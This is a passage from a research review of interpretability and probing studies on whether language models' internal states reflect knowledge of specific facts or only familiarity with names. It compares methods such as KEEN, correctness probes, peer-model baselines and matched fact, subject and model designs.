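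There is a good case for reading these features as self-knowledge. The researchers selected them using the model's own answers rather than the entities' fame. The features work across four unrelated kinds of entity, and they influence refusal, attribute extraction and the model's answers about whether it knows someone. A model that had to decide when to refuse would benefit from a signal of how much it can recall. Such a signal could count as self-knowledge even if it sometimes failed on a particular question, just as a person may know a lot about Obama but not his shoe size.

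On the familiarity interpretation, the features respond to how often a name appeared in the training data. Models usually store more facts about familiar names, so sorting entities by whether the model answers correctly would find these features anyway, especially with the middle group removed. Chat training could make the model refuse when a name is unfamiliar, because unfamiliar names often lead to errors. This explains the features' influence on behaviour without a separate record of what the model can recall. It also explains why models make confident errors about famous people and why the small Bielik model can recognise athletes it can't describe accurately.

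A transformer's hidden state at a name can't depend on the words that come after it. In "Barack Obama was born in", a feature at "Obama" therefore can't reflect that the question will be about his birthplace. The known-entity feature is also active when no fact is requested, as in "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men". The plausible self-knowledge claim is that the feature tracks whether the model knows facts about Obama in general, not whether it knows the requested one.

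To separate this claim from familiarity, a researcher needs names that the model has met equally often but knows different amounts about:

| | Model gets most attributes right | Model gets most attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name common in training text | Well-known person | Familiar name, few facts stored |
| Name rare in training text | Obscure person, facts stored | Obscure person, few facts stored |

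Ferrando and colleagues mostly compare the top left cell with the bottom right, where familiarity and knowledge differ together. The informative comparisons are within each row. If the features track recallable knowledge, known-entity features should be more active on the left than on the right, and unknown-entity features should be less active. Activity should be the same in both cells of a row if the features track only familiarity.

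With an open training corpus, researchers could do this by counting mentions of each entity, then matching known and unknown entities of the same type on mention count and number of name tokens. They should put the entities with one right answer back in and check whether the features' activity rises steadily with the number of correct attributes. As before, they should let the joint count of subject and answer vary.

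A training experiment would avoid relying on imperfect counts. Researchers could train a model on texts that mention invented people equally often and give them equally ordinary names. The texts would state facts about half of these people, such as a birthplace and a profession, and mention the other half only in passing, for example in guest lists. If the known-entity features were more active for the people with stated facts, exposure to the names alone couldn't explain the difference.

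## Hidden states that predict whether the answer will be right

The hidden state of the prompt's last token can reflect the question being asked, unlike a feature at the subject's name. Several groups have trained probes to predict from this state, before the model starts answering, whether its answer will be right. Topic, wording and the model's familiarity with the name can all help such a probe, so the meaning of its score depends on the baseline it is compared with.

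### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, left out the question altogether. They gave six models the prompt "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the hidden states of the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way up. Their probe, KEEN, uses this average to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. The data covered 3,472 PopQA subjects with about five questions each. They compared KEEN with page views and with probes on two other internal signals:

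| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.25–0.32 |
| Last MLP output | 0.49–0.59 |
| Last attention output | 0.50–0.63 |
| KEEN (hidden states) | 0.58–0.68 |

The comparison understates popularity as a predictor, because a few very famous subjects dominate a correlation with raw page views. A footnote gives results for a thresholded logarithm of page views instead. In a second task, predicting how much of a generated biography is true, the change of scale raised popularity's correlation for Vicuna 13B from 0.37 to 0.65, while KEEN's was 0.66. KEEN still had the higher correlation in every test, but at least one large gap came mostly from using raw page views.

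KEEN may also detect the subject's type. When Pythia 12B's hidden state strongly promoted the word "Players", the subject was often a football club such as Aston Villa or AC Milan. The model correctly answered 60 and 75 per cent of the questions about those two clubs, compared with an average of 35 per cent. A subject's type largely determines which questions a dataset contains about it, and none of the baselines included the subject's type.

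The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. Accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 on average and the KEEN score by 0.18. Fine-tuning can't change a subject's page views, so KEEN must track something in the model. But the paragraphs exposed the model to the subject's name as well as to facts, so KEEN could still be tracking familiarity. Gottesman and Geva don't claim that KEEN detects single facts. It might estimate that a model will be right about Napoleon 55 per cent of the time, but that estimate wouldn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

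### Probes that read the whole question

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a deliberately simple probe on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

direction = average state before right answers − average state before wrong answers

A question's score is its position along this direction. They fitted the direction on TriviaQA and tested it there and on other question sets. One baseline was the model's stated confidence. The other was a classifier trained on embeddings of the question text from an OpenAI model, which contain nothing from inside the model under test. Each cell gives the AUROC of the text classifier, then that of the probe:

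| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Countries of cities | Olympic medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
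| Mistral 7B | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.67 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier outperformed the probe for every model except the largest, but the probe nearly always did better on the other datasets. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifier had learned regularities specific to trivia questions, while the probe found a more general signal of the model's competence.

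That general signal could be familiarity, since the baselines did not include page views. The city questions differ only in the city's name. On the birth-year questions, Mistral 7B's right answers with the highest scores were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. A signal that tracked how famous each person is would produce the same ranking.

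In the earlier *FactCheckmate* (2024), a probe on hidden states predicted errors with more than 70 per cent accuracy, while a classifier applied to the questions themselves performed close to chance. The paper concludes that question difficulty doesn't contribute. But text predicts correctness well in *No Answer Needed* and in the sentence-encoder baseline of Seo and colleagues, so it is safer to conclude only that this classifier found no signal in these questions.

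The end of the question may not be the best place to look. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, searched the question and the answer in Qwen3.5-9B and found most of the usable signal in the answer's tokens. A weak result before the answer therefore doesn't rule out a stronger signal once the model starts answering.

### Another model as the baseline

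A second language model is a more demanding baseline than question text, because its hidden states also reflect familiarity with the names. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of a peer that had read the same question. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On three sets of factual questions, a peer's states predicted correctness about as well as the model's own for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's own states predicted its correctness better than a peer's did, and they were usually also the best peer states for predicting the other models' correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that two models of about 70 billion parameters had little special ability to predict their own correctness.

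Much of what these probes detect is therefore shared across models. Ashuach and colleagues also reduced questions to their names and nouns and found that familiarity with these concepts accounted for a substantial part of the predictive power on factual questions.

The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding a signal private to each model's own states, since two models are both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. They therefore scored the same probes on only the questions where the models disagreed. In a version that added Qwen-3-32B as a possible peer, the three models' own states now had an advantage of 0.03 to 0.08 over the best peer's in the best layer. The reported figures imply AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 for a model's own states and 0.48 to 0.55 for the best peer's.

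Part of that advantage comes from how the questions were selected. If a peer's state reflects the peer's own success, it will be misleading about the target model's success on these questions, because the peer is right whenever the target is wrong. The result is still evidence that a model's state holds something specific to that model. That could be recall of the fact, or it could reflect the name appearing more often in one model's training data than in the other's.

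### ConfabQA

Kazei designed the ConfabQA questions so that a probe couldn't succeed just by noticing that a question concerns a recent event. They cover science, history, culture and cinema in three categories:

| Category | Questions | Answered correctly by Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the training cutoff | 143 | 62% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 20% |

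The obscure category separates error from recency because the model often gets its questions wrong even though the answers were probably in the training text. One question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger).

Kazei's probes are logistic regressions on hidden states reduced to 16 dimensions. Four baselines used no hidden states:

- the words and word pairs in the question
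- simple features of the text, such as its length, any year it mentions and the number of capitalised words
- the same features plus the topic
- the same features plus the topic and the difficulty category

The measure of interest is:

gain = accuracy of the probe in its best layer − accuracy of the best baseline

For Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

| Prediction | Questions | Always guessing the larger class | Best baseline | Probe | Gain (points) |
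|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

Before the cutoff, the probe beats constant guessing by 32 points, but 29 of those points can be obtained from the question text alone. This is partly because Kazei generated the questions from templates, and some templates are much easier for Qwen than others. Among facts from before the cutoff, Qwen answered 77 per cent of the history questions correctly but only 27 per cent of the cinema questions, so a classifier can predict an error just by recognising a film-award template.

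The hidden state adds more when the task is to tell refusals from wrong answers. All the refusals concern events after the cutoff, but the gain is even larger among questions about those events, so the probe isn't just detecting recent dates. Kazei's explanation is that the model's computation determines whether it refuses, so something inside the model must encode that outcome, whereas the correctness of an answer depends on the world and the model need not represent it at all.

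The steering results are consistent with this explanation. A large push along the correctness direction corrected 17 per cent of 30 wrong answers, and an equal push in the opposite direction corrected the same percentage. Most of the changes came from a few questions where the model was already close to the right answer.

### A much larger gain for Llama

On ConfabQA as a whole, the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B also added little to the prediction of correctness, with gains of 1.7 and 2.4 points. Kazei then tested Qwen and Llama on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Refusals counted as incorrect at first, and a second test removed them:

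| Questions and model | Gain, refusals included | Gain, refusals removed | Probe, refusals removed | Best baseline, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +3.3 | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | +20.8 | 82.4% | 61.6% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | +9.6 | +9.4 | 69.4% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | +21.3 | +17.7 | 74.2% | 56.5% |

Refusals explain only about a sixth of Llama's gain. On PopQA, the last two columns suggest that most of the difference between Llama's gain and Qwen's arises because question text predicts Qwen's errors much better than Llama's. Llama's text baseline is 14 points less accurate than Qwen's, while its probe is only 3 points more accurate. Kazei instead argues that a weaker baseline doesn't explain the difference, and concludes that Llama's hidden state contains much more information about correctness. On TriviaQA, the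 better probe does account for a little over half of the difference.

One reason could be that Qwen guesses more often. It refused under 2 per cent of the PopQA questions, so many of its correct answers may be lucky guesses on easy relations, and the wording of a question reveals its relation. Llama refused 63 per cent, and whether its remaining answers are right may depend more on the particular subject, about which these baselines have very little information.

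### Whether familiarity could explain Llama's gain

None of the four baselines includes page views. Kazei used PopQA's popularity figures for the answers only to draw equal numbers of questions from five popularity bands. This ensures a wide spread of popularity in the sample but doesn't match right and wrong answers by popularity.

The baselines also use very little of the subject's name. The word-based classifier ignores any word or word pair that appears in only one training question, which will exclude much of what distinguishes one PopQA subject from another. The other baselines count capitalised words without recording which words they are. If Llama's hidden state reflects how familiar a name is, nearly all of that information will count as a gain over the baselines.

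Page views alone would probably not account for the whole difference in accuracy between the text baseline and the probe. If they predicted Llama's correct answers as well as they did GPT-3's, they would classify a balanced set of answers with about 68 per cent accuracy, assuming normally distributed scores. If they were also independent of the wording, adding them to the text baseline would raise its accuracy from 62 to about 71 per cent, still well below the probe's 82.

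But page views measure familiarity poorly. Under the same assumptions, Llama's familiarity with the subjects could explain the whole gain if it correlated with page views at about 0.5 within each group of answers. A correlation that low is plausible, given how weakly Wikidata counts can track training frequency. Llama's result shows that its hidden state contains much more information than these text features do, but not that the extra information concerns the requested fact.

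The obscure category in ConfabQA is only a rough control for popularity, because Kazei assigned questions to it by judgement. It includes a question about who was US president from 1909 to 1913, and Qwen answered Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft.

### Transfer between question sets

Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three question sets and applied it unchanged to the other two. The margins here are over always guessing the larger class, so they don't show what the probe adds to question text:

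| Model | Average margin on the same set | Average margin on other sets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 points | 15.2 points | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% |

Llama's figure depends heavily on the two transfers to ConfabQA, which supply more than half of its total margin on other sets. The probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA reached about 94 per cent there, but for Llama, recency is still a proxy for correctness on this benchmark. Llama answered 81 per cent of the pre-cutoff questions correctly but only one of the 488 later ones, so a rule that called every pre-cutoff answer right and every later one wrong would score 93 per cent.

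Refusals could help the probe transfer too. This test still counted them as errors, and Llama refused nearly all the post-cutoff questions and most of PopQA, so a probe that predicted refusals would do well on both sets. A probe that tracked familiarity would also transfer, because questions about well-known names are easier in almost any question set. Successful transfer makes it unlikely that a probe relies on the wording of one dataset, but it doesn't rule out either of these explanations.

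The failures are also ambiguous. Gemma's probe, trained on ConfabQA, was right on only 38 per cent of PopQA, where always predicting an error would be right on 80 per cent. The probe may still have ranked the PopQA questions usefully but had the wrong threshold there for calling an answer correct. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show whether the ranking was useful.

### How certain the ConfabQA results are

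The single-run gains for Qwen change when Kazei repeats the analysis on 30 random samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers:

| Questions | Gain in the original run | Average over 30 samples | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.4 | +4.3 | 1.7 to 7.5 |
| Before the cutoff | +3.0 | +1.3 | −1.1 to 3.6 |
| Obscure only | −2.5 | +1.0 | −2.1 to 6.9 |

The loss among obscure facts becomes a small gain, but neither is distinguishable from zero. That category has only 51 correct answers, so Qwen's hidden state could add several points there or nothing.

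Even these ranges are too narrow, because every sample comes from the same pool of questions. For Llama, the 30 samples gave average gains of 11.4 points before the cutoff and 12.3 among obscure facts, and every sample showed a gain. When Kazei resampled the questions, using one fixed layer and the word-based baseline, the 95 per cent intervals ran from −2.0 to 8.5 and from −3.3 to 11.8. Llama's 25-point gain on PopQA is too large for sampling error to explain, even with just 262 questions per sample.

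Using the best of 29 layers gives the probe an advantage, which averages 0.6 points with shuffled labels. That is too small to explain the gains for refusals or for Llama on PopQA, but it matters for gains as small as those among obscure facts.

Qwen3-1.7B graded its own ConfabQA answers. Grades from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had access to web search, matched 87 per cent of Qwen's and were stricter overall. Under Gemini's grades, the correctness probe's gain over the word-based baseline rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points and the refusal probe's fell from 7.7 to 3.9, so the refusal probe no longer had the larger gain. An automated audit also flagged 22 of the 400 unverified post-cutoff questions as having wrong answers or false premises, and another 43 as ambiguous.

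### How far the answer depends on the model

Kazei favors post-training as the explanation for the contrast between Llama and Qwen. Llama 3's developers added a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it tends to answer confidently and wrongly. Such training might reward a model for representing what it can answer. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Size is a less likely cause, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

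This remains a hypothesis, because the two model families also differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways. Kazei suggests testing it by changing the training recipe within one family. Cencerrado and colleagues' results only partly fit the hypothesis. On TriviaQA, their probe did better than a question-text classifier for Llama 3.3 70B but worse for Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave their text classifier richer embeddings and tens of thousands of training questions, whereas Kazei's baselines learned from a few hundred. These differences in baselines could explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

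Using the same code and questions, a researcher who tested only Qwen could conclude that hidden states add almost no predictive information beyond the question's wording, while one who tested only Llama could report substantial self-knowledge. A more direct test would add PopQA's page views and the relation to the baseline for both models, which would show how much of Llama's 25 points comes from knowing which subjects are famous.

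## Comparisons that keep the subject, the fact or the question fixed

Adding page views and the relation to a baseline controls only for properties a researcher has measured. Two footballers with equal page views may still differ in how often the training text names them, how their names split into tokens, or in some other way nobody has measured. If a model gives one right and one wrong answer about the same footballer, none of these can explain the difference. Holding an item fixed equalises all its properties, measured or not. It also avoids the proxy errors that left half of the false difference in place in the example with misfiled subjects.

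Something still has to change, or the model would give the same answer each time. Whatever changes is then a possible confound:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What is free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, different wording | Subject, relation, answer, model | Length and form of the prompt, the kind of reply it invites |
| Same subject, different relation | Name, familiarity, model | Relation, answer, how often the training text states the fact |
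| Same question, different model | Prompt and true answer | Training data, size, architecture |
| Same fact at two points in training | Prompt, true answer, architecture | Everything else the model learned or forgot in between |

These comparisons also use only cases where the outcome changes. A same-fact comparison excludes facts that the model gets right under every wording or wrong under every wording. The results therefore describe borderline facts, which the model may get wrong for different reasons than facts that were absent from its training data.

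### The same fact in different words

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for facts that the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 gets right under one wording and wrong under another. They wrote up to four templates per relation, which gave more than 30,000 prompts, and counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first ten tokens. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" by stating that this was not clear from the biographical information.

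They then followed the first token of each answer through the layers at the end of the prompt. They used the logit lens and also the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer because early layers may not yet use the format of the last one. For each relation, they found the layer where the token most often ranked first by the logit lens, and then averaged over relations:

| Token followed | Ranked first | In the top five |
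|---|---|---|
| Right answer, successful wording | 78% | 93% |
| Right answer, failed wording | 31% | 57% |
| Wrong output, failed wording | 68% | 93% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors occur because the model fails to retrieve the fact in the middle layers. In some cases the right answer's score does rise there, but the MLPs in later layers then lower it and raise the wrong answer's score.

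The gap between 78 and 31 per cent partly follows from the labels. When a wording succeeds, the right answer is the token the model is about to produce, so it is bound to rank high in the late layers. Comparing the two tokens the model actually produced is fairer, and the gap is then much smaller (78 and 68 per cent).

Those two tokens differ in when they appear. With the tuned lens, the probability of right answers rises steeply at around layer 20 of 32, while wrong outputs already have some probability in the earliest layers. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign of guessing. But when they sorted about 200 errors by hand, only a little over half named a wrong entity. The others were uncertain or irrelevant replies, which often begin with a common word such as "not". An early-layer lens may favour common words whatever the question is, so the curves may differ partly because they compare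 names with ordinary words. *The Shape of Wisdom* gives this explanation some support. It studies four models choosing from fixed sets of answers, and their wrong answers appear at one layer, just as right ones do.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the output token's curves. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 88 per cent accuracy, and with 82 to 88 per cent across four models. However, the classifier doesn't benefit from the fixed-fact design, because it judges each curve separately, with all the facts pooled. They also shuffled the curves before setting aside a fifth for testing, so different wordings of one fact could appear in both the training and test sets. A better score for this design would be how often the classifier ranks a fact's successful wording above its failed one, tested on facts absent from training.

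Popularity was only weakly linked to these errors. Errors occurred under slightly more of the four wordings when the subject had fewer page views, and the type of error didn't depend on page views. Popularity can't explain a difference between two prompts about the same fact, because both name the same subject.

The wording can still explain a difference. A question and an unfinished sentence differ in length, in their last token and in the reply they invite. A researcher could cancel these effects by pairing two facts that respond to the same two wordings in opposite ways. Suppose a signal is the sum of a fact effect f, a wording effect w, and an amount r that is present only when recall succeeds:

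| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | f₁ + w_A + r (right) | f₁ + w_B (wrong) |
| Fact 2 | f₂ + w_A (wrong) | f₂ + w_B + r (right) |

Subtracting wrong from right within each fact and adding the results gives:

(w_A − w_B + r) + (w_B − w_A + r) = 2r

The fact and wording effects both cancel, provided that they simply add up.

There should be some facts that the model gets right only with one phrasing of the question and others that it gets right only with the other phrasing. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with more natural rephrasings in 104 tests and found no significant effect of phrasing after correcting for the number of tests. This doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, since average accuracy can stay the same while a model does better on some facts and worse on others.

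*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tests a Gemma and a Llama model on many more wordings, with 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five decoding settings. An error is a "semantic illusion" if any variant produces the right answer and a "confabulation" if none does, excluding cases where the model's answer expresses uncertainty. The labels change little after about ten paraphrases.

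For the median semantic illusion, 17 per cent of the paraphrases produced the right answer in Gemma and 13 per cent in Llama. At 17 per cent, four independent paraphrases would all fail nearly half the time (0.83⁴ = 0.47), so a study with four wordings would miss many facts that the model can produce. But a model that guessed among six plausible answers would also be right about 17 per cent of the time. The paraphrases didn't make the right answer more probable on average, which is evidence against hints in the wording but not against lucky guesses.

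*Hallucination-R1* (2026) follows a few such failures through the layers, measuring how much the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one that a paraphrase produced. In one example, the right answer is Greek. The original question produces a growing preference for Greek in the late layers, while two paraphrases shift that preference to "film" and "English". The paper suggests that early processing is largely intact. That is hard to judge from this measure, because a lens often can't decode either answer from the early layers, even if something has already gone wrong there.

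*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) keeps the wording fixed as well. It runs each query twice, once followed by a correct token and once by an incorrect one, and compares the two runs at every layer. This shows how a model processes a wrong answer supplied by someone else, which may have little to do with why the model produces one itself. The two supplied tokens can also differ in frequency, unless each token is the correct continuation of one query and the incorrect continuation of another.

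### The same subject with a different relation

The prompts "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and "Barack Obama worked in the city of" are identical up to the end of the name. The hidden state at the name is also identical because it can't depend on later words. If a model completes one prompt correctly and the other wrongly, neither the length of that state nor the activity of an entity-recognition feature at the name can explain the difference. The final token's attention and hidden state can still differ between the prompts, but not because one name is more familiar than the other.

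The subject's state may still matter, since it could contain Obama's workplace but not his birthplace. Detecting that would require a probe for the specific attribute, because an overall measure of the state is the same in both prompts.

Cheang and colleagues describe a comparison that keeps both the subject and the answer fixed. In their example, a model uses the same association between Obama and Chicago to say that he studied there, which they treat as true, and that he was born there, which is false. (Obama studied elsewhere but taught law in Chicago, so the example works with "worked" in place of "studied".) If the model uses the same association in both cases, its internal states may look much the same even though only one statement is true.

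This illustrates their argument and is not a separate experiment. The main studies of subject processing, attention and entity features don't compare right and wrong answers about the same subject, although some had the data to do so. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, asked several questions about each film or player but labelled the whole entity as known or unknown.

A same-subject comparison would still have to account for differences between relations. Countries are easier to guess than directors, and a person's profession may appear in the training text far more often than their birthplace. The crossed calculation works here too, with relations in place of wordings. It needs one person whose birthplace the model gets right but whose profession it gets wrong, and another for whom the reverse is true. As when matching on mention counts, researchers should let the joint count of subject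 and answer vary.

### The same question put to two models

When one model answers a question correctly and another doesn't, the two cases share the subject, the wording, the length of the true answer and any fault in the answer key. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, provide a good example of how scarce such cases are. They gave 600 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA to LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. Both are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Each model answered three times, and the researchers counted a question as wrong only if all three answers missed:

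| | Dream right | Dream wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA right | 194 | 25 |
| LLaDA wrong | 34 | 347 |

The two models agree on 90.2 per cent of the questions. Only the other 59, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong, can separate the effect of the model from that of the question. If the models' successes were independent, accuracies of 36.5 and 38 per cent would produce about 281 disagreements. There are far fewer because the models mostly fail on the same questions, presumably because both were trained on the same popular facts and can guess the same easy answers. The design is meant to remove this shared difficulty, which also makes the usable pairs rare.

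With so few cases, only a large difference would be detectable. With 25 questions of one kind and 34 of the other, the AUROC would typically differ from 0.50 by about 0.08 even if there were no real signal. Reducing that to 0.03 would take about 400 disagreements, or roughly 4,000 questions at this rate of disagreement.

Some of the 59 may also come from the scoring rule. Dream's answers vary more, which gives it more chances to include the right one. In 27 of the 34 cases that only Dream got right, LLaDA had mostly repeated a single wrong answer.

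Darshan and colleagues studied how easily detectors catch errors and didn't compare the models' internal states on the 59 questions, but their other results are relevant to output confidence. LLaDA mostly repeated the same wrong answer on 248 of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, while Dream did so on 84. When asked for Dickens's unfinished novel, LLaDA gave *Bleak House* three times and Dream gave three different wrong answers. The subject's popularity can't explain this difference, so whether an error looks confident must also depend on the model and how it samples.

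Repeated errors were harder to detect than scattered ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset that the study tested, even when the detector used a different measure of variation from the one used to sort the errors. A detector that used only the steps of a single diffusion run could still separate repeated errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79.

In Ashuach and colleagues' study, the small advantage of a model's own states on such disagreements appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recalling stored facts. They found no consistent advantage at any layer on mathematical problems.

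Two models can still differ in how familiar they are with the same name. Their hidden states also have different coordinates and scales, so comparing the raw length of Obama's vector in LLaDA and Dream would mean little. A researcher could rank each signal's values within each model before comparing them, or choose models that differ as little as possible, such as two checkpoints from one training run.

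### The same fact before and after learning

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. If a model gets a question wrong at one checkpoint and right at a later one, the question is the same and only the model's weights have changed. But those weights also reflect everything else in the intervening text, so a signal could rise simply because training changes all hidden states. Subtracting the change for facts that stay unknown deals with this general drift:

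effect of learning = change for newly learned facts − change for facts still unknown

Exposure to the names remains a problem, because the newly learned subjects probably appeared more often in the training data during the interval. With the LMEnt models, researchers could look up those mentions and compare subjects that appeared equally often.

Forgotten facts would be especially useful for separating knowledge from familiarity. Gottesman and colleagues found that the largest LMEnt model forgot about 5 per cent of the most frequent facts between checkpoints, even though the names kept appearing in its training data. If an internal signal fell when the model forgot these facts, familiarity would be a poor explanation for the signal. Gottesman and colleagues tested only the models' answers, but they released the checkpoints, so others could measure the internal signals.

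Researchers can control more confounds by inventing the facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects, each with a random answer for each of 16 relations. There are no famous subjects, informative names or common answers, so the confounds found in real question sets are absent. Every subject has the same number of facts and frequency does not vary, so the setting leaves out frequency effects, as the paper acknowledges.

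In their account, a subject's vector is roughly a sum of its 16 answers, and the relation tells a small MLP which one to extract. The vector needs a length (number of dimensions) that grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. When it has too few, the stored answers overlap and the model makes errors:

| Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that give the same subject's answer to another relation | Median rank of the right answer in errors |
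|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3% | 41% | 114 |
| 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
| 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| 64 | 99% | 70% | 2 |

At 48 dimensions, the model puts 36 per cent of its probability on the right answer and 34 per cent on the subject's other answers. A random wrong answer would belong to the same subject 0.37 per cent of the time. The model has evidently stored much of the information about the subject but can't reliably select the right answer. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, so that the MLP had to store the facts, a model of similar accuracy mistakenly gave one of the subject's other answers less than half as often (39 per cent).

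These errors resemble a model giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, and they occur without any difference in popularity. However, all 16 relations share one set of possible answers, so the toy model can give a profession when asked for a birthplace. Real models usually get the type of answer right, which should prevent many such mix-ups. Ravfogel and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether factual errors in pretrained models arise this way.

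The toy models show that errors can occur at equal familiarity, but measuring how familiarity changes a signal would require varying how often the invented names appear and how often the text states their facts. Tong and colleagues did part of this when they changed the frequency of one fact about fictional people.

### Facts a model has stored but fails to recall

Even when a comparison keeps the subject, the fact or the question fixed, researchers need to specify what "unknown" means. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in their benchmark but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Extended reasoning let reasoning models recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, but at most 20 per cent of those they hadn't encoded. Since each fact needs only one step, the researchers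 think reasoning mainly helps the models retrieve the answer, though it could also help them infer it.

Another comparison held the facts fixed and reversed the question. A model might be asked where Oasis played their first gig or, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Models therefore probably encode the link between the band and the club in many cases where they fail to name the band.

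The mix of missing and inaccessible facts changes with model size. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 per cent at 27 billion, so most of the smaller model's unknown group consists of missing facts.

This can make the same signal look very good in one model and nearly useless in another. Suppose a signal is 1 whenever a fact is stored and 0 otherwise, and every correct answer comes from a stored fact. If a small model has stored a tenth of the facts labelled unknown, the signal separates known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.95. If a large model has stored six sevenths of them, as Gemini-3-Pro had for obscure subjects, the AUROC falls to 0.57. The signal detects stored facts perfectly in both models, but the AUROC falls because the labels are based on whether the model recalled each fact.

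Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried to find the inaccessible facts by keeping the question unchanged, supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model write the rest. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

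The first token also reveals part of the answer. If a model is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", it may guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each one both its own first token and its partner's. Every token was correct for one question and incorrect for another, which cancels any effect of the token itself. They used questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared first tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability.

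The four models tested this way continued the correct start more confidently for 60 to 67 per cent of the questions, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They therefore had some relevant information beyond the cue, but not necessarily the fact itself, because a general association between Paris and the Olympics could produce the same preference.

The results also suggest that "known" and "unknown" are not sharply separate. The cue corrected about two thirds of the errors when the model had already ranked the right first token between second and fifth, but fewer than a third when at least a thousand other tokens ranked higher. Without the cue, Llama-3.1 8B reached the right answer in at least one of 16 sampled reasoning attempts for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors.

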